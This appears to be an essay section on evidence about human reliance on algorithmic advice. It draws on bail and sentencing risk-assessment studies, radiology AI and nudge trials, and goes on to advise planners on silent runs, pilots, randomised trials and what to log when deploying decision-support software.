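In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation only when the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the experiment's first year. The judge chose a signature bond, which requires only a written promise to return to court, rather than cash bail in 705 of 943 cases without the assessment (74.8%) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (74.4%).

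The tool seems to have influenced the judge, even though that result makes it look as if the judge ignored it. In the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation cut disagreements with it by about a fifth. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time.

Both results can be true because the judge had been departing from the recommendation in both directions. Without the assessment, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation in 20.7% of cases and harsher in about 9.4%. If the two groups had a similar mix of recommendations, as random assignment should roughly ensure, both figures must have fallen by a few points with the assessment. The judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others, a change the average does not show. The same pattern occurred among Green and Chen's participants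 and in Virginia.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. In their raw counts, 79% of women received a signature bond without the assessment and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. They describe the data as preliminary.

The trial may understate the tool's influence. The same judge saw the assessment in about half of the cases and could have learned from it, as Green and Chen's participants did, and applied those lessons to the other half. The trial also can't show how much judges vary, because the 2020 analysis covers only one, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out.

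### Good and bad overrides

Judges vary widely in how well they override the algorithm. In their 2023 study of bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared that group with the 70% whom the algorithm rated safest. The better-chosen group was the one with fewer missed court dates and new arrests. This method separates skill at predicting misconduct from a preference for leniency.

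The team used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, and the outcomes of those people help with the estimate.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The judges who did better had similar politics and experience to the others and overrode at similar rates, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

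Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which factors mattered when they set money bail. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more successful ones put more on mental health, drug problems and financial resources. Their answers fitted the patterns in the court records. Judges' accounts of what they consider can therefore be informative, even if judges are poor at noticing how much a recommendation affects them.

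### Judges who say they ignore the tool

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing instrument and called it useless or a waste of time. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it.

The instrument gave judges very little information. An early version showed them a person's risk score and how it compared with other people's. After years of objections from the public and from inside the legal system, the commission removed the controversial features one by one. In the final version, judges see the words "Additional Information" if the person's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. Judges who see "Additional Information" can't tell from it whether the risk is low or high. The extra information is usually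 a report on the defendant's background, which the commission hoped would help judges identify people for alternatives to prison.

Pruss attributes the lack of use to these changes, to counties' existing customs about when to order background reports, and to poor communication with judges. She argues that distrust of algorithms can't explain the lack of use.

Interviews alone might understate a tool's influence, but the commission's own early analysis of sentencing data also found that this tool had no effect. An unchanged average could hide changes in opposite directions, as it did in Wisconsin, but the records and interviews together are fairly good evidence that this tool did little. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Those who did probably knew more about risk assessment than most, so she is unlikely to have simply found the judges who had never heard of the tool.

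### Which contradictions disappear?

| Method | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online experiment | 554 lay people | Influence of the score on risk estimates | 0.61, where 1 is full adoption |
| Online experiment | 1,040 lay people, split between estimates and decisions | Share of defendants detained | 42.1% with the score, 44.5% without |
| Sentencing records, Virginia | Judges and prosecutors | Incarceration on either side of the cutoff | 6 points lower with the recommendation |
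| Sentencing records, Virginia | Judges and prosecutors | Share of recommended defendants who received an alternative | Less than half |
| Randomised trial, Wisconsin | One judge | Share of signature bonds | 74.4% with the tool, 74.8% without |
| Randomised trial, Wisconsin | One judge | Disagreement with the recommendation | 24.5% with the tool, 30.1% without |
| Bail records, mid-Atlantic city | Bail judges | Misconduct compared with the algorithm's at the same release rate | 90% of judges did worse, 10% better |
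| Interviews, Pennsylvania | 15 judges and several officials | What they say about using the tool | Judges overwhelmingly ignore it |

Much of the apparent conflict between lay participants and judges disappears when both are measured by their decisions. The conflict appears when an influence of 0.61 on lay people's estimates is compared with courts' rejection of most recommendations for leniency. But the score changed lay people's detention rate by only 2.4 percentage points, while Virginia's recommendation changed incarceration near the cutoff by 6 percentage points. A large change in estimates is therefore no reason to expect a large change in decisions. The two figures don't show that judges rely more on the advice than lay people do, because the first averages over all defendants and the second covers only those close enough to the cutoff that a point or so changed the recommendation.

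A score can also change average sentences while most judges truthfully say they ignore it. Suppose 80 of 100 judges never look at the recommendation, and the other 20 become 30 percentage points less likely to incarcerate someone who has one. Across all 100 judges, incarceration falls by 6 points, the same as in Virginia. An economist would find a clear effect in the records, even though four in five judges would tell an interviewer that the tool is irrelevant.

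The real distribution in Virginia was probably less extreme, but Stevenson and Doleac found that some courts responded to the score much more than others. Earlier research that Pruss cites found that Virginia judges differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in how closely they followed it. For this tool, then, the findings from studies of attitudes and studies of records are consistent.

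The studies of overrides are harder to reconcile. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, while the Dane County judge made fewer mistakes on two outcomes than the recommendations would have. Part of this conflict comes from how the studies compared judges with the tools. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment recommended cash bail in over a third of cases and the judge imposed it in about a quarter, so following the tool would have meant being harsher as well as choosing different people. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by fixing the release rate. A similar comparison in Dane County might make the tool look better, but a study of one judge could not show whether that judge resembled the 10% who did better than the algorithm or the rest.

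Virginia and Pennsylvania both wanted to identify people who could safely avoid prison. Court records show an effect in one state and none in the other, so the difference can't come from trusting interviews over records.

### Does diagnostic imaging show the same pattern?

Radiology is a useful second case because the participants in laboratory experiments can also be professionals. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Agarwal and colleagues gave algorithmic predictions to professional radiologists. Without contextual information about the case, the predictions did not, on average, make the radiologists more likely to decide correctly.

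The unchanged success rate doesn't necessarily agree with the ethnography of the breast department, because it doesn't mean that the radiologists ignored the advice. If a radiologist changes 20 diagnoses because of the tool's predictions, correcting 10 mistakes and introducing 10, her accuracy stays the same even though she relied on the tool 20 times.

Randomised screening trials assign women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, and can show whether the whole arrangement finds more cancers or saves staff time. They can't by themselves show that radiologists followed the AI's marks, because a screening programme can also use AI to sort the images, for example by sending only suspicious ones to a second reader. The programme could then find more cancers because it used radiologists' time better. A trial could therefore succeed even if an ethnography found that radiologists ignored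 the marks.

The imaging evidence therefore fits the pattern in the courts, but it is weaker. A screening trial could strengthen it by recording each radiologist's opinion before and after she saw the marks, at least for a sample of cases.

### The four explanations again

Differences in measurement are the best supported of the four candidate explanations. The evidence comes from within single studies, where the people, tool and setting stay the same. The loan participants seemed to rely heavily on the score or not at all, depending on whether they gave estimates or decisions. The Dane County judge seemed to ignore the assessment until researchers counted disagreements.

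The choice of participants explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. Judges therefore don't automatically disregard a score, at least when their decisions have no real consequences. Both lay people and most of the mid-Atlantic judges tended to lose accuracy when they departed from the algorithm.

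The groups differed most clearly in how they treated young defendants. In the 2019 experiment, lay participants tended to rate them as riskier than their scores indicated, while Virginia's judges were lenient to those with high scores. Legal training could explain this, but so could the task. The lay participants were predicting behaviour, while the judges were choosing a punishment, and a judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to give both groups both tasks.

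A 20-minute experiment can't reproduce some of the ways a real setting affects the use of advice. Virginia's courts seem to have used the score less as the years passed. The score could also affect sentences through plea bargaining, without going through the judge. The state's separate score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, but average sentences for the offenders it covered fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for leniency. The Kentucky bail study and the election study make this motive plausible but don't prove it.

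Differences between the tools probably explain a good part of the contrast between Virginia and Pennsylvania. Virginia's tool can recommend a decision ("Recommended for Alternative Punishment"), while Pennsylvania's recommends only that the judge get more information ("Additional Information"). But Pennsylvania's tool became so uninformative because of opposition to it, so the tool and the situation aren't fully separate explanations. The commission could test how much the tool matters by showing judges the earlier, more detailed version in a random half of cases. If sentences still didn't change, county customs and poor communication would be the likelier causes.

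## Which kind of evidence should guide a prediction about a real deployment?

An organisation about to install a tool needs a prediction about its own staff, whom researchers have probably never studied. It may want to know whether they will open the tool, whether the advice will change their decisions, or whether results will improve. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, a judge-advisor experiment measures whether advice changes people's decisions but not whether they would open the tool, and a field experiment may measure output but neither of these.

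### From a laboratory figure to a workplace prediction

Suppose an insurer plans to give its claims handlers software that recommends either paying a claim or investigating it. The handlers keep the decision. The share of decisions that the software changes is then

share of decisions changed = consultation rate × share of disagreement cases × share of those in which the worker follows the advice

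Suppose handlers open the recommendation for half of all claims, would have decided differently in 20% of those, and follow the software in 40% of these disagreements. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. Out of 1,000 claims, handlers open 500 recommendations, disagree with 100 and change 40 decisions. (All these numbers are invented.)

A laboratory study of the same handlers might report only the last factor, 0.4. A manager who concluded that the software would change 40% of decisions would overestimate its effect tenfold. The software couldn't change that many decisions if its advice differs from the handlers' own judgment on only 20% of claims. A weight of advice of 0.4 would be even less useful to her, since it need not mean that any decisions changed.

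Results improve only if more of the 40 changes correct a mistake than introduce one. Suppose a later audit finds that the software was right in 25 of them and the handler's original view was right in 15. The insurer then gets ten more decisions right per 1,000, an improvement of one percentage point.

### Where each factor can come from

Usage logs from a similar workplace can give only a rough estimate of how often people will consult the tool, because usage there partly reflects how hard managers promoted it, as the reminder emails at Microsoft showed. Ethnographies are more useful for finding out why people might not open it, for example because the advice would arrive after they had decided. Asking staff in advance is easy, but people are bad at predicting their own reactions to technology.

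The disagreement rate is the easiest factor to measure before a launch. The insurer can run the software on current claims without showing handlers its recommendations, then compare those recommendations with the handlers' decisions. The insurer doesn't need to know which decisions are correct, and nobody has to change how they work. No published study can supply the figure, because it depends on this software and these handlers.

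Experiments can give a first estimate of how often people follow advice they disagree with, preferably using professionals and realistic cases. Withholding the advice at random in real work is better, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, where seeing the recommendation removed about a fifth of the judge's disagreements with it. (That figure also reflects any cases in which the judge received the recommendation but didn't read it.)

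Multiplying the three factors works only if they describe the same cases. Suppose half the insurer's claims are hard and half are easy. The software disagrees with handlers on 30% of the hard claims and 10% of the easy ones. Handlers would follow it in half of the disagreements over hard claims but a tenth of those over easy ones. In an experiment that showed them every recommendation, the overall disagreement rate would be 20%, and handlers would follow the software in 40% of disagreements, as before.

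If handlers open the software only for hard claims, it changes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5% of decisions. If they open it only for easy claims, perhaps because a manager counts clicks, it changes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The first prediction is 15 times the second, even though the three averages are the same in both cases.

The factors also affect one another over time. If the tool often disagrees with staff about trivial matters, they may stop opening it. Staff may also learn from the tool and disagree with it less, which leaves fewer decisions for it to change. Its measured effect would then shrink as its influence grew, as may have happened at Penda when clinicians began to trigger fewer red signals.

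### Does behaviour in the laboratory carry over?

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, examined economic games that measure generosity and trust, such as one in which a person divides $10 with a stranger. They argue that behaviour in these games depends on moral concerns, scrutiny by others, context, who volunteers and the size of the stakes, all of which can differ outside the laboratory.

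Their best example is List's study of sports-card dealers. When dealers knew they were in an experiment, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a card show, where they didn't know anyone was recording them, higher offers brought little improvement in quality unless the dealer's reputation was at risk.

Levitt and List expect their concerns to matter most in games with a strong moral component, so the argument about scrutiny probably applies less to guessing a stranger's weight. A participant may still use advice partly because the experimenter chose to display it. Scrutiny at work can be much stronger than in a laboratory, as it was for the judges seeking re-election, and it can make people more or less likely to follow the advice.

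The short length of experiments is a more direct problem for research on advice. Levitt and List cite a field experiment in which workers who received a "gift" from their employer worked harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder after that. An experiment that gives people an hour with an unfamiliar algorithm likewise measures their first reactions. Weekly use of Microsoft 365 Copilot also fell after the first weeks.

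One defence of laboratory experiments is that they aren't meant to predict magnitudes. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *American Psychologist* that artificial findings can be interesting because they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, make the stronger claim that most economics experiments are meant to generalise, but only in the direction of their effects. On this view, Logg and colleagues' airline task predicts that professionals will also use an algorithm less when the alternative is their own judgment, but not how much less.

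The direction of an effect found in the laboratory carries over to the workplace only if a stronger cause keeps changing behaviour in the same direction and no other difference between the two settings reverses the effect. Its size carries over only if the effect is also proportional to the cause and independent of everything else that differs. The conditions for size are rarely plausible for advice, because the effect of a recommendation depends on workload, habits and who takes the blame.

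The weaker condition can fail too. Kessler and Vesterlund describe research on charity auctions in which even losing bidders pay. These auctions raised more money than other fundraising methods in the laboratory, but less in the field, because many potential donors stayed away. The laboratory experiments were based on the assumption that everyone would take part, and judge-advisor experiments rest on a similar assumption.

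Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the reversal to the fact that the early experiments didn't let people opt out, not to laboratory methods in general. This is fair, since an experiment can include that option. But a charity that had relied on those experiments would still have chosen the wrong auction.

A buyer also needs to know the size of the effect, because a tool may be worth buying if it changes 4% of decisions but not if it changes 0.5%. Kessler and Vesterlund report that the economist Colin Camerer distinguishes experiments that seek general principles from those meant to inform policy, and accepts that generalising is crucial for the latter. A planner is asking a policy question even if the experiment she reads was designed to seek general principles. Levitt and List argue that a laboratory number is better than none, provided that a model connects it to the setting of interest. The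 insurer's three-factor calculation is a crude model of this kind.

### Why published effects may be too large

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared the effects of nudges in academic papers with their effects in government programmes. Nudges are interventions, such as reminders and simpler letters, that leave people's options and financial incentives largely as they were. In the academic papers, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government nudge units, covering 23 million people, it raised take-up by 1.4 points.

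Both sets of studies were randomised trials, so the gap isn't simply between laboratory and field. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, made worse by small samples. According to their 2020 working paper, the median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government ones, and the typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By a rough calculation, an estimate from such a trial must reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a significant positive result must overstate it at least threefold. The published average is therefore too high when journals and researchers favour significant results. The nudge units had kept records of all their trials, so this selection did not affect their average.

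Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. Academic trials more often involved in-person contact, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. Staff at these units also reported tighter institutional constraints, which left their interventions further from the designs they wanted. A published trial of an AI tool may similarly include coaches and engineers who won't be there when another employer installs the tool.

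Nudges aren't algorithmic advice, so the results don't justify dividing published effects of advice by six. They do support giving more weight to large trials and asking vendors for all their results. Consulting people who have run such programmes may also help. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the effect in the government trials, the median was 4 points overall but 1.95 among nudge practitioners, which was much closer to the actual effect.

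### How a trial can change the behaviour it measures

Even a large trial in the right workplace can mislead if people respond to the advice differently during the trial than they would in deployment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Raji and Liu, models a judge's "responsiveness", the probability that she follows a recommendation she disagrees with. This is the last factor in the insurer's calculation. Raji and Liu let responsiveness depend on the design of the trial, whereas researchers usually treat it as a fixed trait of the judge.

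In one version of the model, judges pay more attention to advice they see often, because they prefer a consistent way of working. Suppose responsiveness is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases that come with advice. If a trial gives a judge advice in a random half of her cases, her responsiveness is 0.4. After a full launch, it would be 0.6. If she disagrees with 20% of recommendations, advice changes 8% of the decisions for which she sees it during the trial, but would change 12% after the launch.

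The bias can also go the other way. A judge or doctor may have limited capacity to act on warnings, and respond less as they accumulate. Suppose the software would flag half of all cases, and responsiveness is 0.6 minus 0.4 times the share of all cases that carry a visible warning. In a trial that shows advice in half the cases, a quarter of all cases carry a visible warning, so responsiveness is 0.5. After a full launch, half of all cases carry one, and responsiveness falls to 0.4. The trial would then overstate the effect, putting it at 10% of decisions instead of 8%. Responsiveness could also fall because people see the software make errors, and a full launch would expose them to more errors.

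These results follow from assumptions, not from observations of judges. Raji and Liu applied their models to data from the Wisconsin trial, assigning its cases to simulated judges. Changing which simulated judges saw the advice altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women defendants and hardly at all for white men. This shows that the trial's design could have mattered a good deal, but it doesn't establish that the design did matter.

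The original researchers tested whether advice in one case affected the judge's decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share of cases with advice the same, so it couldn't detect an effect of that share. No analysis of a single judge who always received advice in about half the cases could detect it either.

A better design would assign the tool to some people for all their cases and to others for none. It could also give some people advice in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters. But such trials need many participants, since with only two judges nobody could separate the tool's effect from the differences between them.

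### The case against always preferring field evidence

The results of a field experiment in one organisation may not hold in another. Levitt and List point out that their caution about generalising applies equally to data from natural settings, and that findings about sumo wrestlers or card traders don't transfer smoothly to other markets. Since use of the same tool can vary so much between firms, logs of how an organisation's own staff used its last tool may be a better guide than a trial of the new tool elsewhere.

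Field experiments are also slow. The trials of GitHub Copilot began in 2022, but the article reporting them appeared only in 2025. Laboratory experiments can test a new model within weeks, although their results go out of date as well.

The total effect measured in a trial is also hard to adjust for a new tool if the trial didn't measure the parts of that effect. Suppose a field experiment finds that advice changed 4% of decisions, and a competitor then buys a newer model that disagrees with staff half as often. If people open and follow the advice at the same rates as before, it will change 2% of decisions. The competitor can make this adjustment only if the trial recorded how often the old tool disagreed with staff. For predicting the effect of a new tool, a laboratory experiment on why people follow advice may therefore be more useful than a field experiment that reports only output.

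But field experiments remain the best evidence on whether results improve, because the control group shows what would have happened without the tool.

### An order of evidence for planners

For someone planning a deployment, a sensible order is to start with evidence that is cheap and local:

1. Check the logs of earlier tools, to see who opened them and whether use lasted.
2. Run the new software silently, to measure how often it disagrees with staff.
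3. Watch people do the job, to learn when the advice would reach them and what they could check it against.
4. Read field experiments on similar tasks and tools for a plausible range of effects, giving the most weight to large trials that reported everything.
5. Use laboratory experiments to choose between designs, such as showing advice automatically or after a click, and to fill in a following rate if nothing better exists.
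6. Run a pilot, and replace the borrowed figures with its results.

The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering the evaluation as early as possible when designing the intervention. The silent run is a good reason to start early, because once everyone has seen the advice, it is too late to learn what they would have decided without it.

The pilot should have stages. After the silent run, a small group can use the tool for a few weeks while the organisation fixes false alarms and bad timing. Results from this stage shouldn't count as the tool's effect, since the tool is still changing. Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* reports that the 2026 edition of the government's evaluation manual has a new annex on this approach. The manual calls it "test and learn" and places it before any full-scale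 assessment of impact.

The next step is a randomised trial. The College of Policing, in its guidance to British police on AI tools, calls this the most robust way to evaluate impact. Assigning the tool by person or team keeps exposure close to what it would be after a launch. The software can also hide its advice in a random tenth of the cases handled by people who have the tool, to show whether they now decide differently without it. Where a missing warning could injure someone, the organisation should rely on comparing teams instead of hiding advice. The trial should last several months, since early results can mislead, as they would have at Penda.

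| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including hidden ones, with the software version | To measure disagreement and see whether updates change it |
| Whether and when the worker opened the recommendation, and how hard the case was | To measure consultation and see which cases prompt it |
| The final decision, and any edits to the inputs or the recommendation | To measure following and catch changes that override counts miss |
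| The reason for an override, with "I disagree" as an option | To separate bad advice from bad timing |
| The worker's own answer before seeing the advice, for a small random sample | To check the disagreement rate without changing how people handle most cases |
| The outcome, with independent checks on a random sample of cases | To learn whether the changes were improvements |
| The number of cases waiting | To see whether workload changes any of the factors |

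Logs won't record people using a chatbot on their phones or talking to a colleague, so the pilot also needs some observation and an anonymous survey.

The three factors also help determine how large the trial must be. In the insurer's example, the software would improve accuracy by one percentage point. If handlers now get 80% of claims right, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 25,000 claims in each group. A manager who believed the software would change 40% of decisions, with the same balance of good and bad changes, would expect a ten-point improvement and plan for about 200 claims in each group. Her trial would probably miss the one-point improvement, and she might wrongly conclude that the software was useless.

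Changes in decisions are much easier to detect. If the software changes 4% of decisions, disagreement with it should fall from 20% to 16%, which a trial could detect with about 1,400 claims in each group. (Assigning the software by handler raises all these sample sizes, because one handler's decisions tend to resemble each other.) A small organisation may therefore learn whether the advice changes decisions but need larger trials elsewhere, or audits of the changed decisions, to judge whether the changes are improvements.

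Keeping a small random group without the tool for a while after the launch would show whether its effect lasts. A major software update can suddenly change how often the tool disagrees with staff, so the organisation should repeat the silent run before installing one.
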